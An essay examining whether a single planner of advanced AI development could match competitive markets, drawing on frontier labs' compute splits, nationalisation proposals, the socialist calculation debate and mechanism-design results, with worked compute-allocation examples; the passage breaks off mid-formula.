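# Centralised or competitive development of advanced AI: can one planner with learned objectives match market outcomes?

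## What is being compared

In late 2026 a handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Each decides what to research, what to sell, how fast to go and how much to spend on safety. Centralised development would give those decisions to one body. Its supporters hope for more safety, more security or a fairer split of the profits, while its opponents doubt that one decision-maker could match the results of competition. The disagreement raises an old question in economics, whether a planner can do as well as a market, and a newer one, what changes when the planner estimates its goals from data on people's choices instead of writing them down.

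A *planner* is a single company, state or international body that sets the objectives and allocates the resources for all advanced AI development in its territory. It works through a *single project*, an organisation with no domestic rival. Under *competitive development*, several developers each choose their own products, research and speed, and gain or lose customers and investors depending on the results. Together they produce the *market outcome*, which consists of the products, the prices, who gets access, the pace of research and the level of risk. The market outcome is the natural benchmark for a planner because the planner would replace it, but it need not be the best achievable outcome.

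### What a frontier developer does with its compute

A frontier developer trains AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this work as a chain of steps in which researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merge the ideas that work into a main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest. The developer then serves the finished model to customers through a chat product or a connection that other firms' software can use.

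Training and running AI models requires *compute*, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Compute must be divided among three uses: serving customers, capability research (making models better at tasks) and safety research (finding out whether models behave as intended, and preventing harm when they do not).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an unusually clear breakdown of its compute spending when it filed to go public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went on paying customers and up to 7% on free access. The remaining two-thirds or so paid for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. OpenAI's breakdown is available only as estimates for 2024 and 2025, which the research group Epoch AI built from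 press reports. The 2025 estimate is in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer and period | Serving customers | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about a quarter | about three-quarters |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at most 44% | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at most 27% | at least 66% |

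The categories do not match perfectly (Anthropic's free access falls outside both columns), but OpenAI clearly moved towards serving customers and Anthropic towards research. The two companies compete for many of the same customers yet arrived at quite different divisions, so there is no single market division that a planner could look up and copy.

Most research compute goes to experiments. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models accounted for a minority of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on research and training compute in 2024.

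Safety research received only about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, and 12% of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If that week was typical, and research took about two-thirds of Anthropic's total compute, safety research received roughly 4% of the total. Anthropic calls its figures conservative because, when work advances safety and capability equally, it counts that work as capability work. The company also cautions that compute is a poor measure of effort where research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). Safety research and model development still compete for the same finite compute, money and skilled researchers, as Anthropic acknowledges in its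 draft prospectus, summarised in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

Customers want more of Claude than Anthropic has the chips to supply, so every chip in a research cluster is one that could have earned revenue. Economists describe this kind of scarcity with a *shadow price*, the extra value that one more unit of a scarce resource would yield in the best allocation. If the best use of one more chip-hour would add four dollars of value, the shadow price is four dollars, whatever rent the company pays. The company's accounts don't show this price. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute, $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, is an average over everything the company did, not the value of one more unit.

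How Anthropic sets the split is not public. Tom's Hardware quotes the filing's description of compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which sounds much like central planning. OpenAI provides an example of such planning within one firm. In August 2026 it placed security restrictions on research with its Astra model. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up about 85% of the loss, as researchers put the hardware to other uses.

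Each developer already plans internally on a large scale, and answers to customers who can leave. Some also depend on an outside market for chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, by contrast, belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips. Centralisation would remove the rival developers, and perhaps the outside market for chips too.

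### The industry in late 2026

Five American developers had the most compute at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's median estimates ranged from the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips for OpenAI to about 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, with wide margins of error. These estimates are already out of date. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the previous two quarters combined, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are among the strongest models on public sale. Both companies have to release new models often, and Anthropic states in its draft prospectus that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is necessary to stay competitive. In September 2026 it released Opus 5.5 to counter OpenAI's GPT-6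 Astra while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American models. Their developers have far less compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, and developers with less compute try to catch up by using their chips more efficiently.

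### Four things "centralised" can mean

One private company might outgrow, buy or merge with its rivals until it alone develops advanced AI in its territory. It would then be a planner in the full sense, though it would still have shareholders and customers. Rising costs make this more likely. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected training runs to cost tens of billions of dollars before long, which would shut out all but the richest companies and states.

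A national project puts a state in that position. The state might own the developers outright or merge them into a programme it directs. This ends domestic competition but not competition from abroad. An American project, for example, would still be competing with Chinese developers, and might be under as much pressure to hurry as any company is now.

An international project pools the work of several states. Belfield favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow as the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that such a project would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than one run by a company or a single nation. Until that last step, it would still be one bloc's project with rivals outside it.

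The last arrangement, a *common rule*, has no planner. It binds every developer to the same limit but leaves them separate. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, independent auditors would check the disclosures, and a cap would limit the share used for capability research. In their worked example, capability research drops from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and other research from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI) by one year. They think a year is probably not enough, and would use it to set up something more durable.

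People call all four arrangements "centralisation", but they differ so much that an objection to one may not apply to another. A cap like Larsen and Dean's fixes one quantity and leaves the rest to competition, so nobody tells Anthropic what to build or what to charge. A national project fixes everything, and it concentrates power in a way that a cap does not.

### The dispute over nationalisation

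During 2026 state control of AI went from speculation to an ordinary political question. In March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it might have been better for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), though Futurism reported that he added this did not seem likely on the current trajectory. In June Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argued in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that state ownership, whether outright or through equity stakes, would replace the market's way of discovering which ideas work with political decisions. In July Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argued that partial state ownership had already begun through equity stakes, subsidies, procurement and control over compute. In October Ackerman (2026),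 in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for nationalising the companies, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction.

Much of what politicians have proposed is milder than central planning. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take 50% stakes in the big AI companies. President Trump has also shown interest in stakes, and his administration already holds 10% of the chipmaker Intel, as Dolan recounts in *Automatic for the people?*. A stake gives the state a claim on profits, but it makes the state a planner only if the state uses its votes to direct research, products and compute. Kalash would rule that out by capping or suspending the state's voting rights. However, a state that owned half of every large developer could coordinate all of them if it chose to.

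### Can a planner match the market, and should it try?

Participants in this dispute tend to run two questions together. The first is whether a planner can match the market outcome, that is, whether a single project could supply products as useful, at prices as low, with research as productive. The second is whether the market outcome is worth matching. Thierer's argument about discovery bears on the first question. Ackerman's complaint bears on the second, and it would stand even if the present companies were perfectly efficient. The same is true of the criticism Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) make in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They write that both companies began as safer alternatives to corporate AI and then gave way to the market incentives they had feared.

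The standard for the second question is *welfare*, the benefits to everyone affected minus the costs, including harms to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Market prices reflect what customers will pay, so they can leave out harm to bystanders, such as someone whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack. The largest such harm would be a catastrophe. Its risk over time can be expressed as a *hazard*, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. At an invented hazard of 1% a month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year is about 11%, and at half that rate it is about 6%. Nobody knows the true rate, but a planner with duller products and longer waiting lists could still leave people better off if it lowered the hazard, and a planner that copied the market perfectly would copy its risks too.

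Some evidence suggests that developers would not choose the present pace themselves. A joint statement from 2026, which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark reproduced in full, says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research, a pressure that theorists have tried to explain with models of technology races. Anthropic's conduct fits the statement. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, took the filing to mean that the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says its compute figures would probably shift under such coordination. The statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company criticised for its speed has a motive to blame its rivals. If competitive pressure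 does keep developers from slowing down, that supports a common rule at least as well as it supports a planner.

### Goals written down and goals learned

A planner needs an objective, which can be specified or learned. A *specified objective* is a goal written down in full before anyone pursues it. For example, the manager of a school canteen could require that every lunch has two vegetables, costs less than £3 and is ready by half past twelve. A *learned objective* is a goal estimated from data such as choices, ratings or comparisons, and then pursued as if it were the true one. The manager could instead record what pupils pick for a month, estimate from this what they like, and plan her menus to give them as much of it as possible.

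The written menu may satisfy every clause and still produce food that children throw away. The learned one may drift towards chips, because the till counts portions sold, while the manager cares about healthy, contented children. Portions sold are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of what they value. The till also doesn't record the pupils who gave up on the canteen and bring sandwiches.

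Written goals rely on proxies too. The sponsors of a compute cap care about how fast dangerous abilities grow, but an auditor can only count compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore look for a definition of capability work that still holds when companies relabel what they do. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research.

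Like the canteen manager, competing developers have to learn what to provide, and they do so from subscriptions, usage and users' ratings, as three food vans outside the school gate would learn from their takings. A van that misjudges what pupils want loses customers to the others, a warning the canteen would not get if it were the only place to eat. But if chips sell best at all three vans, competition will not lead them to offer vegetables.

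## When a planner can reproduce a market exactly

A planner who already knows what each unit of compute is worth in every use could match a perfectly competitive market exactly, as two results known as the welfare theorems show. The theorems also show when a market falls short of the best achievable outcome, as it does in AI development.

### The two welfare theorems

An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. According to the first welfare theorem, a competitive market reaches such an allocation when supply equals demand for every good at the prevailing prices. This holds if every buyer and seller is too small to influence prices, if people know what they are buying, and if everything they care about has a price, including harm to bystanders and goods to be delivered years from now.

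The proof starts by supposing that some other allocation would leave Ann better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Ann's new bundle of goods must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's must cost at least as much as what they have now, assuming that people can always use a little more money. The new allocation therefore costs more in total than everything the economy produces. But competitive firms already produce whatever is worth most at those prices, so the economy can't produce the new allocation.

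An efficient allocation can be unfair. Giving one person nearly everything can be efficient, because any change would make that person worse off. Under the second welfare theorem, a society that prefers a different efficient allocation can redistribute money or property first and then leave the rest to the market, since some set of competitive prices will lead to the allocation it wants. This theorem further requires, roughly, that both production and people's wants show diminishing returns, which rules out large economies of scale. It also assumes that the state can redistribute without changing how people behave. Murrell (1991), in *Can Neoclassical Economics Underpin the Reform of Centrally Planned Economies?*, points out that this assumption fails when people have private information and can use it to their own advantage.

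Under these conditions, every efficient plan has a set of shadow prices, and a competitive market that began with the right distribution of property would arrive at the same prices.

### One hundred units of compute

For example, a planner might have 100 units of compute to divide between a coding assistant and a translator. Each service does its most valuable jobs first, so each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. One more unit is worth 12 − 0.1x dollars to the coding assistant's users when it already has x units, and 8 − 0.1y dollars to the translator's users when it already has y units.

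With 50 units each, another unit would be worth $7 in coding and $3 in translation, so moving one across gains about $4. The planner should keep moving units until there is nothing more to gain, which happens when the two marginal values are equal:

12 − 0.1x = 8 − 0.1y, where x + y = 100

The answer is 70 units for coding and 30 for translation. One more unit would then be worth $5 in either service, so the shadow price of compute is $5. Each service's value is the area under its line up to the amount used. This is 12 × 70 − 0.05 × 70², or $595, for coding and 8 × 30 − 0.05 × 30², or $195, for translation, which gives a total of $790. An even split would yield $750, and giving everything to coding would yield $700.

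Suppose many small sellers, instead of a planner, rent out the same 100 units at a price p. Coding users buy until the next unit is worth less than it costs, so they want 120 − 10p units. Translation users want 80 − 10p. Total demand is 200 − 20p, which equals the 100 available units when the price is $5. At that price coding users take 70 units and translation users take 30, which is the same split the planner chose, and the price equals the planner's shadow price.

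Users pay $500 for compute that is worth $790 to them, so they gain $290. A planner could also charge $5 a unit, or it could hand out the same 70 and 30 units free, which would leave the total value at $790 but make users $500 better off and the owners of the compute $500 worse off. That total counts a dollar of value equally whoever receives it, so a rich user's trivial request can outrank a poor user's urgent one.

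### Lange's trial and error

The planner in this example used the two value formulas, but in the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a planner could manage without them. He was answering the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who had claimed in 1920 that socialist planners could not calculate which of many feasible projects were worth their cost. Mises reasoned that if the state owned every factory and machine, nobody would trade them, so they would have no prices for planners to use.

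Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, set out Lange's reply, though they side with Mises. Consumers would still choose what to buy and workers where to work. The state would own the firms and tell their managers to use the cheapest methods and to set price equal to *marginal cost*, the cost of producing one more unit. A planning board would lower a good's price when inventories piled up and raise it when they ran out. Economists often call this the Lange–Lerner procedure, because Abba Lerner developed much of the same theory.

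Suppose the board runs the procedure on the 100 units of compute, starting at a price of $3 and raising it by 2.5 cents for every unit of shortage.

| Round | Price | Coding demand | Translation demand | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | $4.00 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | $4.50 | 75 | 35 | 10 |
| 4 | $4.75 | 72.5 | 32.5 | 5 |

The shortage halves each round, and the price approaches $5. If the board starts too high, say at $6, users want only 80 units and the same rule brings the price down. This works only if the step is small enough. At 10 cents per unit of shortage, the price would jump from $3 to $7, where users want only 60 units, then fall back to $3 and repeat the cycle forever.

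The board needs to know only the size of the compute shortage. It doesn't have to know what the compute is worth to each user, because users reveal enough about that through how much they request. This works only if they make their requests honestly and their wants stay stable long enough for the price to settle. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek objected that costs and wants change constantly, and that people discover them only by competing.

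Lange later thought that computers had made even the trial and error unnecessary. Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, quotes Lange's remark that an electronic computer could solve the equations "in less than a second". The equations for two services can be solved by hand. A faster computer helps with a large system of equations, but someone still has to supply numbers like the 12, the 8 and the 0.1.

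Lange's own confidence in the scheme seems to have wavered. In 1945 a publisher invited him to revise his study of socialism for a second edition. Kowalik (1987) reports in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society* that he first agreed but then declined, because the original was too far from his view by that time. Kowalik thinks the most likely explanation is that Lange had come to favour a mixed economy with a full market. No country adopted Lange's procedure. The closest attempts, in Yugoslavia from 1950 and Hungary from 1968, gave state-owned or socially owned firms more independence and exposed them to market signals. Dabrowski describes the results as mixed in *The undelivered promise of market socialism*.

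### Where AI development breaks the conditions

Training a frontier model costs a great deal once, while answering one more question with it costs little by comparison. Suppose that neither service in the example can run until someone spends $600 on training the model behind them. The model is worth training because it yields $790 of value. But renting out the compute at a single price brings in at most $500, at $5 a unit. A competitive seller would lose $100, so it would not train the model. A planner could train it, charge $5 and cover the missing $100 from taxes. Lange's managers would also have trouble here. They would never recover the cost of training if they priced at marginal cost, and they may not find an output with the lowest average cost, because every extra user lowers the average.

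Real developers do train models, partly because they have some power over their prices, unlike the small sellers in the theorem. They are a few large companies whose products customers can tell apart. Suppose one company owned all 100 units and could charge the two groups of users differently. It would earn the most by charging $6 for coding and $4 for translation. All the compute would still be in use, but 60 units would go to coding and 40 to translation, and total value would fall from $790 to $780. The company would collect $520, more than competitive sellers would but still too little to pay for the $600 model. It would have to offer plans at several prices to collect more of the value.

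Fixed costs also affect how many models there should be. Users gain from variety, but each additional model means paying for training again. Murrell notes that markets determine the number by profit rather than total benefit to consumers, and that economists can easily construct cases in which a market produces too many varieties. A second company might spend another $600 on a nearly identical model, mainly to win the first company's customers. A planner would save the $600 but might cut a model that many people preferred. Murrell thought that only evidence could settle whether planners' bureaucratic costs outweigh the market's mistakes about variety, and nobody had gathered that evidence by 1991.

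Knowledge spills over to rivals through published papers, imitation and staff who change jobs. Suppose a $12 million project would find a cheaper way to train models. It would save the company funding it $10 million and save rivals $15 million. The company will turn the project down, even though it would save $25 million in total. A planner in charge of every laboratory would fund it. The same reasoning applies to safety research. If one developer finds a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in its models, its rivals' customers also benefit without paying for it.

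Some people buy nothing but still bear some of the risk. Suppose each unit of compute used for coding also helps attackers and does $2 of damage to outsiders. One more unit for coding is then worth 10 − 0.1x to society, and the best split becomes 60 and 40. That split yields $780 of value and $120 of damage, which leaves $660. The competitive market still chooses 70 and 30, which leaves $650 after $140 of damage. A tax of $2 on each unit used for coding would lead competitive sellers to the better split, so central planning is not the only remedy.

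The monopolist had already arrived at 60 and 40 by pursuing profit. In this example, breaking up the monopoly without taxing the damage would lower welfare from $660 to $650. One market failure can offset another, so a reform that corrects only one may make things worse. A catastrophe is harder to deal with than $2 of damage because nobody knows what tax would match the risk, and no company can pay compensation for more than it owns, so even strict legal liability would leave part of the risk with outsiders.

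Markets also lack prices for the future, such as a price today for AI services in 2031 under each course the technology might take. A company deciding whether to build a data centre therefore has to predict demand, its rivals' plans and what those rivals expect it to do. Murrell cited the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that a fully rational firm in this position needs as much information as a central planner, so the usual case for markets over planning disappears. Murrell concluded that any case for decentralisation has to assume that people are less than fully rational, and that economists had no theory for comparing economic systems on that basis.

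Because of these failures, the market outcome in AI is not the best achievable. A planner could in principle do better by paying for training out of taxes, sharing discoveries and taking harm to outsiders into account. It could also do worse if it misjudged what people value or how large the harms are.

### How well planned economies allocated known goods

The Soviet Union allocated capital and labour by bureaucratic decision for decades, so economists could measure how far its allocation was from the best one. They estimated how output in each branch of industry depended on capital and labour, then calculated how much one more machine or worker would add in each branch. If a machine would add more in steel than in textiles, moving it to steel would raise output, just as moving compute from translation to coding did. The loss from misallocation is the extra output that the best reallocation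 would produce.

Murrell collected estimates of how much output Soviet industry lost by misallocating resources, and the results surprised him. For 13 sectors, Judith Thornton calculated a loss of 2.9% of industrial value added in 1960 and 4.15% in 1964. John Whalley redid her calculation with different assumptions and found that the loss could be as low as 1.5%. The highest estimate came from Desai and Martin's *Efficiency Loss from Resource Misallocation in Soviet Industry* (1983), which studied eight branches and found losses of about 3% to 10%. According to Murrell, the losses grew over time and reached 10% by 1975.

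Every economy misallocates some resources, so Robert Whitesell (1990) compared countries with each other. He found that the Soviet Union would have gained only 2% of its national product by allocating capital and labour as well as the United States did. *Estimation Of Output Loss From Allocative Inefficiency* (Whitesell and Barreto, 1988) had also found only small differences between the two countries, across nine industrial sectors from 1960 to 1984. In the 1990 comparison, Hungary would have gained 20% by allocating as efficiently as West Germany. Hungary's allocation had become less efficient after the 1968 reforms gave firms more freedom, which suggests that planning alone was not to blame.

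Murrell accepted that the planned economies had performed badly, but he thought misallocation of capital and labour among industries did not explain why.

Small losses are weaker evidence of good planning than they seem. In the compute example, a planner who ignored value and split the units evenly would lose $40 out of $790, or about 5%, which is within the Soviet range. A planner who put 10 units in the wrong service would lose just over 1%. Near the best split, misplaced units are worth almost as much as they would be in the right service, so moderate errors lose little value. A single project dividing its chips among existing services could therefore do fairly well even if its planner had little skill.

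The estimates also don't measure whether anyone wanted the goods. Murrell acknowledges that all the studies he reviewed ignored consumer demand, partly because it was hard to measure and partly because planners may not have been responding to it. The blog Nintil quotes the economist Alec Nove's reply to Whitesell, which includes a complaint about "painted scrap-iron proudly described as agricultural machinery". Under these estimates, factories making such machines would have counted as efficient if steel and labour were divided perfectly among them.

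Industry averages can hide misallocation between firms. *Structural change and misallocation. Firm-level evidence from Poland* (2021) covers more than 1,600 manufacturing plants set up under central planning, and finds that misallocation was more firm-specific than sector-specific. Studies of capital and labour across eight or thirteen branches would miss most of that. A 1996 study by Escoe, which Nintil also describes, used data on individual Soviet republics as well as industrial branches. It found that firms produced close to what their inputs allowed but that the inputs were badly allocated. The damage from poor allocation may also last longer than a yearly figure suggests. Hagemejer and Tyrowicz (2022), in *Central planning casts long shadows*, found that misallocation under planning in Poland was associated with slower growth even three decades after planning ended.

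Whitesell interpreted his results as a sign of stagnation. When technology hardly changes, planners have years to even out differences between factories, whereas new methods keep opening gaps between firms that have them and firms that do not. Later evidence fits this interpretation, as Earle (2016) found that reforms tended to widen productivity differences between manufacturers in six economies moving from planning to markets. By the same measure, an AI industry whose best model changes every few months could appear to allocate resources worse than one that produces nothing new.

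## What a planner would have to know

A planner can copy a market's allocation if it has the right numbers, such as what one more unit of compute is worth in each use. Critics of planning have given three reasons why a real planner would not have these numbers. First, the calculation may be too big to finish in time. Second, the facts may be scattered among people who cannot pass them on. Third, the facts may not exist until rival businesses bid against each other and try things out. All three are often called "the calculation problem", but faster computers would address only the first.

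### Too many equations

Early critics of schemes like Lange's doubted that anyone could solve so many equations. In the simplest case the equations form a *linear program*, a problem of finding the largest total within certain limits when everything grows in proportion, so that twice the chips give twice the output. Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, handled roughly 12 million items a year, according to *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026). Ova assumes that a realistic plan for a whole economy would have at least 10 billion variables, because the same good in another place or on another date counts separately. On a machine that performs a billion billion operations a second, solving a plan of that size would take about three billion years according to the classical method's formula, and about six days with the best theoretical method Ova cites.

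A single AI project would face a far smaller problem. If it ran 50 services in 40 data centres and planned each week of the year separately, its plan would have 104,000 variables, which ordinary software can handle.

Fixed costs make planning harder in a way that faster methods for solving linear programs do not address. Suppose a planner has 100 units of compute and three models it could train. Model A needs 60 units and would be worth $90. Models B and C need 50 units each and would be worth $70 each. A offers the most value per unit, but training it leaves only 40 units, too few for B or C, so the total is $90. Training B and C yields $140. The linear program's solution is to train A and four-fifths of B, which does not work because a partly trained model is worth nothing.

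A planner can check every combination of three models, but with 60 models there are more than a billion billion combinations. Nobody knows a method that solves every problem of this kind quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Good software still often gets close to the best plan. Ova points out that markets do not solve the problem either. Their participants reach a tolerable answer by gradual adjustment, without any of them seeing the whole problem. The difficulty of planning with fixed costs is therefore a weak argument for competition.

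### Knowledge that stays with the person on the spot

Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* argues that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among many people, which would be a problem even with unlimited computing power. A shipper knows which lorry is travelling half empty this afternoon, and a warehouse manager knows about some spare stock. By the time a planning board has collected such facts, many are out of date. Some knowledge is also *tacit*, meaning that people use it but can't fully put it into words. An engineer may sense that a training run is going wrong before she can say why.

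Hayek thought prices let people act on each other's knowledge without sharing it. If a flood closes a chip factory, the price of renting chips rises, and a translation company uses fewer of them without hearing about the flood.

An example in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* (Segal, 2006) shows that a planner doesn't need to collect everything either. Two research teams want the same spare cluster, and each privately values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. If both report their exact value, they send four binary digits in total, but two are enough. The first team says only whether its value is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3), and the second team then decides who gets the cluster. If the first team says "low", the second takes the cluster unless its own value is 0. If the first team says "high", the second takes it only if its own value is 3. The cluster always goes to a team that values it at least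 as much as the other does, yet the first team never has to give its exact value.

### The fewest messages that will do

In 1960 the economist Leonid Hurwicz began turning Hayek's claim about prices into mathematics. He described an economic system as a procedure in which people exchange messages, each replying based on what they know about themselves, until the messages settle on an allocation. This let him ask how large the messages have to be. Mount and Reiter answered that question in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (1974) for economies in which people trade existing goods, and Hurwicz independently reached a similar result.

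Suppose K people trade L goods. Any procedure that always leads to a Pareto-efficient allocation, for a range of tastes that includes certain simple standard ones, needs messages containing at least as many independent numbers as a competitive market's. That number is

K(L − 1)

A market with L goods needs L − 1 prices, because one good can serve as money. It also needs the quantities each person trades of L − 1 goods, since their budget determines their trade in the remaining good. The last person's quantities can be left out because they follow from everyone else's. With 1,000 people and 10 goods, this comes to 9,000 numbers. If everyone instead reported all their holdings and tastes, the total would be 19,000 even if a simple formula described their tastes, and it could be far larger otherwise.

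Jordan (1982), in *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient Uniquely*, proved that among procedures that leave nobody worse off than they started and meet some technical conditions, only the competitive market needs so few numbers.

These results are less damaging to planning than they sound. Jordan compares the market with a rule that maximises a particular measure of total welfare without leaving anyone worse off. That rule needs KL numbers, or 10,000 in the example, which is only one more per person than the market needs. A planning board that announces prices, as Lange's would, can use the same messages as a market. Chander (1983) showed in *On the Informational Size of Message Spaces for Efficient Resource Allocation* that a procedure based on ideas for planning socialist economies also uses the smallest possible messages among procedures with similar properties.

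The theorem also depends on how one measures information. A single number with endless digits can encode any amount of data, so Mount and Reiter needed technical conditions to rule out such encodings. In *On the informational size of message spaces*, Walker found that their result holds under some reasonable definitions of informational efficiency, including the one he considers best, but fails under others.

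It also assumes that trades do not harm bystanders and that goods can be divided as finely as anyone likes. Neither assumption is safe in AI. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, studied indivisible items that people may want only in combination, as a laboratory might want a cluster only if it also gets a certain dataset. To find the best way to allocate L such items between two people, a procedure must reveal a price for every possible bundle. There are 2^L − 1 bundles, or 1,048,575 for twenty items, so a market and a planner would both have to settle for a less than optimal allocation.

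Mount and Reiter deliberately leave aside whether people have reasons to send false messages. They also count what it takes to support an efficient allocation once someone has proposed it, not how long it takes to find one. In the earlier example with 100 units of compute, someone first has to find the $5 price, but that price and the split of 70 and 30 are then easy to check, because each group of users only has to confirm that it wants no more and no less at that price.

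### Whether traders find the price

In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith tested whether ordinary people could find a competitive price without anyone calculating it. He used a *double auction*, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when the two meet. Each trader knew only the most they could pay or the least they could accept. By the fifth round they were trading at an average of $2.03, close to the competitive price of $2.00. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), theory also supports Hayek, because it shows that double auctions combine traders' private information more efficiently as the number of traders grows.

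*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI traders would do as well as Smith's by replacing them with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had price limits ranging from $0.75 to $3.25, which made six trades at $2.00 the competitive outcome. The traders were told to maximise profit, and could see past offers but not each other's limits. The researchers ran the market ten times with each of three models, and each run lasted five rounds.

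| Traders | Average price in round 5 | Trades | Spread of prices around $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's human traders | $2.03 | 6 | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.13 | 6.2 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 3.5 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 4.1 | 28.1% | 72% |

None of the three markets fully reached the competitive outcome. The smallest model's market came closest, and it was the only one where prices settled steadily, as they had with human traders. An average price close to $2.00 does not guarantee that traders make most of the possible gains. In the first round, GPT-5.4's prices averaged exactly $2.00, but its market completed only 2.6 trades and missed more than half of those gains.

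The trouble came mostly from haggling. The models usually improved on the best offer by a single cent, and GPT-5.4 rarely closed a deal until the bid and ask were almost equal. Many traders still had no partner when rounds ended after 300 turns. Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds might have produced more trades, and stronger models have come out since. Even so, a market of AI agents may not gather scattered knowledge as well as a market of people does. A planner who used an auction among AI agents to divide compute could have the same problem.

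### Moving the knowledge to headquarters

Hayek's objection rests on the assumption that local knowledge has to stay local. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI will make this less and less true. Their argument uses a model of a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain.

Either the manager or headquarters can own a café's equipment. Both put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, and they bargain over the profits afterwards. The owner can still earn something if the bargaining fails, so the owner gets a larger share and has a reason to try harder.

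The model starts with the benefits of coordination. A manager's extra effort is worth λ times as much when headquarters runs both cafés' equipment together. If she owned her own equipment and broke with headquarters, she would keep a fraction α of what that effort is worth when she works with headquarters but without the coordination. The bargaining formula gives a weight of 1/6 to what she and headquarters can earn as a pair and 1/2 to what she can earn alone. (What all three earn together counts equally under both arrangements.) Her incentive is therefore λ/6 if headquarters owns everything, and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns her equipment. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

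λ > 1 + 3α

Central ownership always strengthens headquarters' own incentive, so it produces more in total whenever this condition holds. If a manager could keep a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 60% more valuable for the condition to hold.

Hayek's objection applies when managers cannot pass on their knowledge and their equipment is useless without it. When headquarters bargains with one manager, owning the other café's ovens then adds nothing, because neither of them knows how to use those ovens profitably. The multiplier λ therefore drops out, and the manager's incentive under central ownership falls to 1/6. This is always less than the 1/6 + α/2 she has when managers own the equipment. Headquarters' incentive is the same either way, so the managers should own the equipment.

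AI reverses this result by turning what the managers know into data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe software that reads old records, systems that learn a skilled worker's habits from recordings of her work, and models that find patterns no person would have noticed. Headquarters can own this data along with the ovens, so the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

Owning data is no use to a headquarters that cannot process it. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can handle only C of them. Central ownership is now better whenever

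λ > (N/C) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

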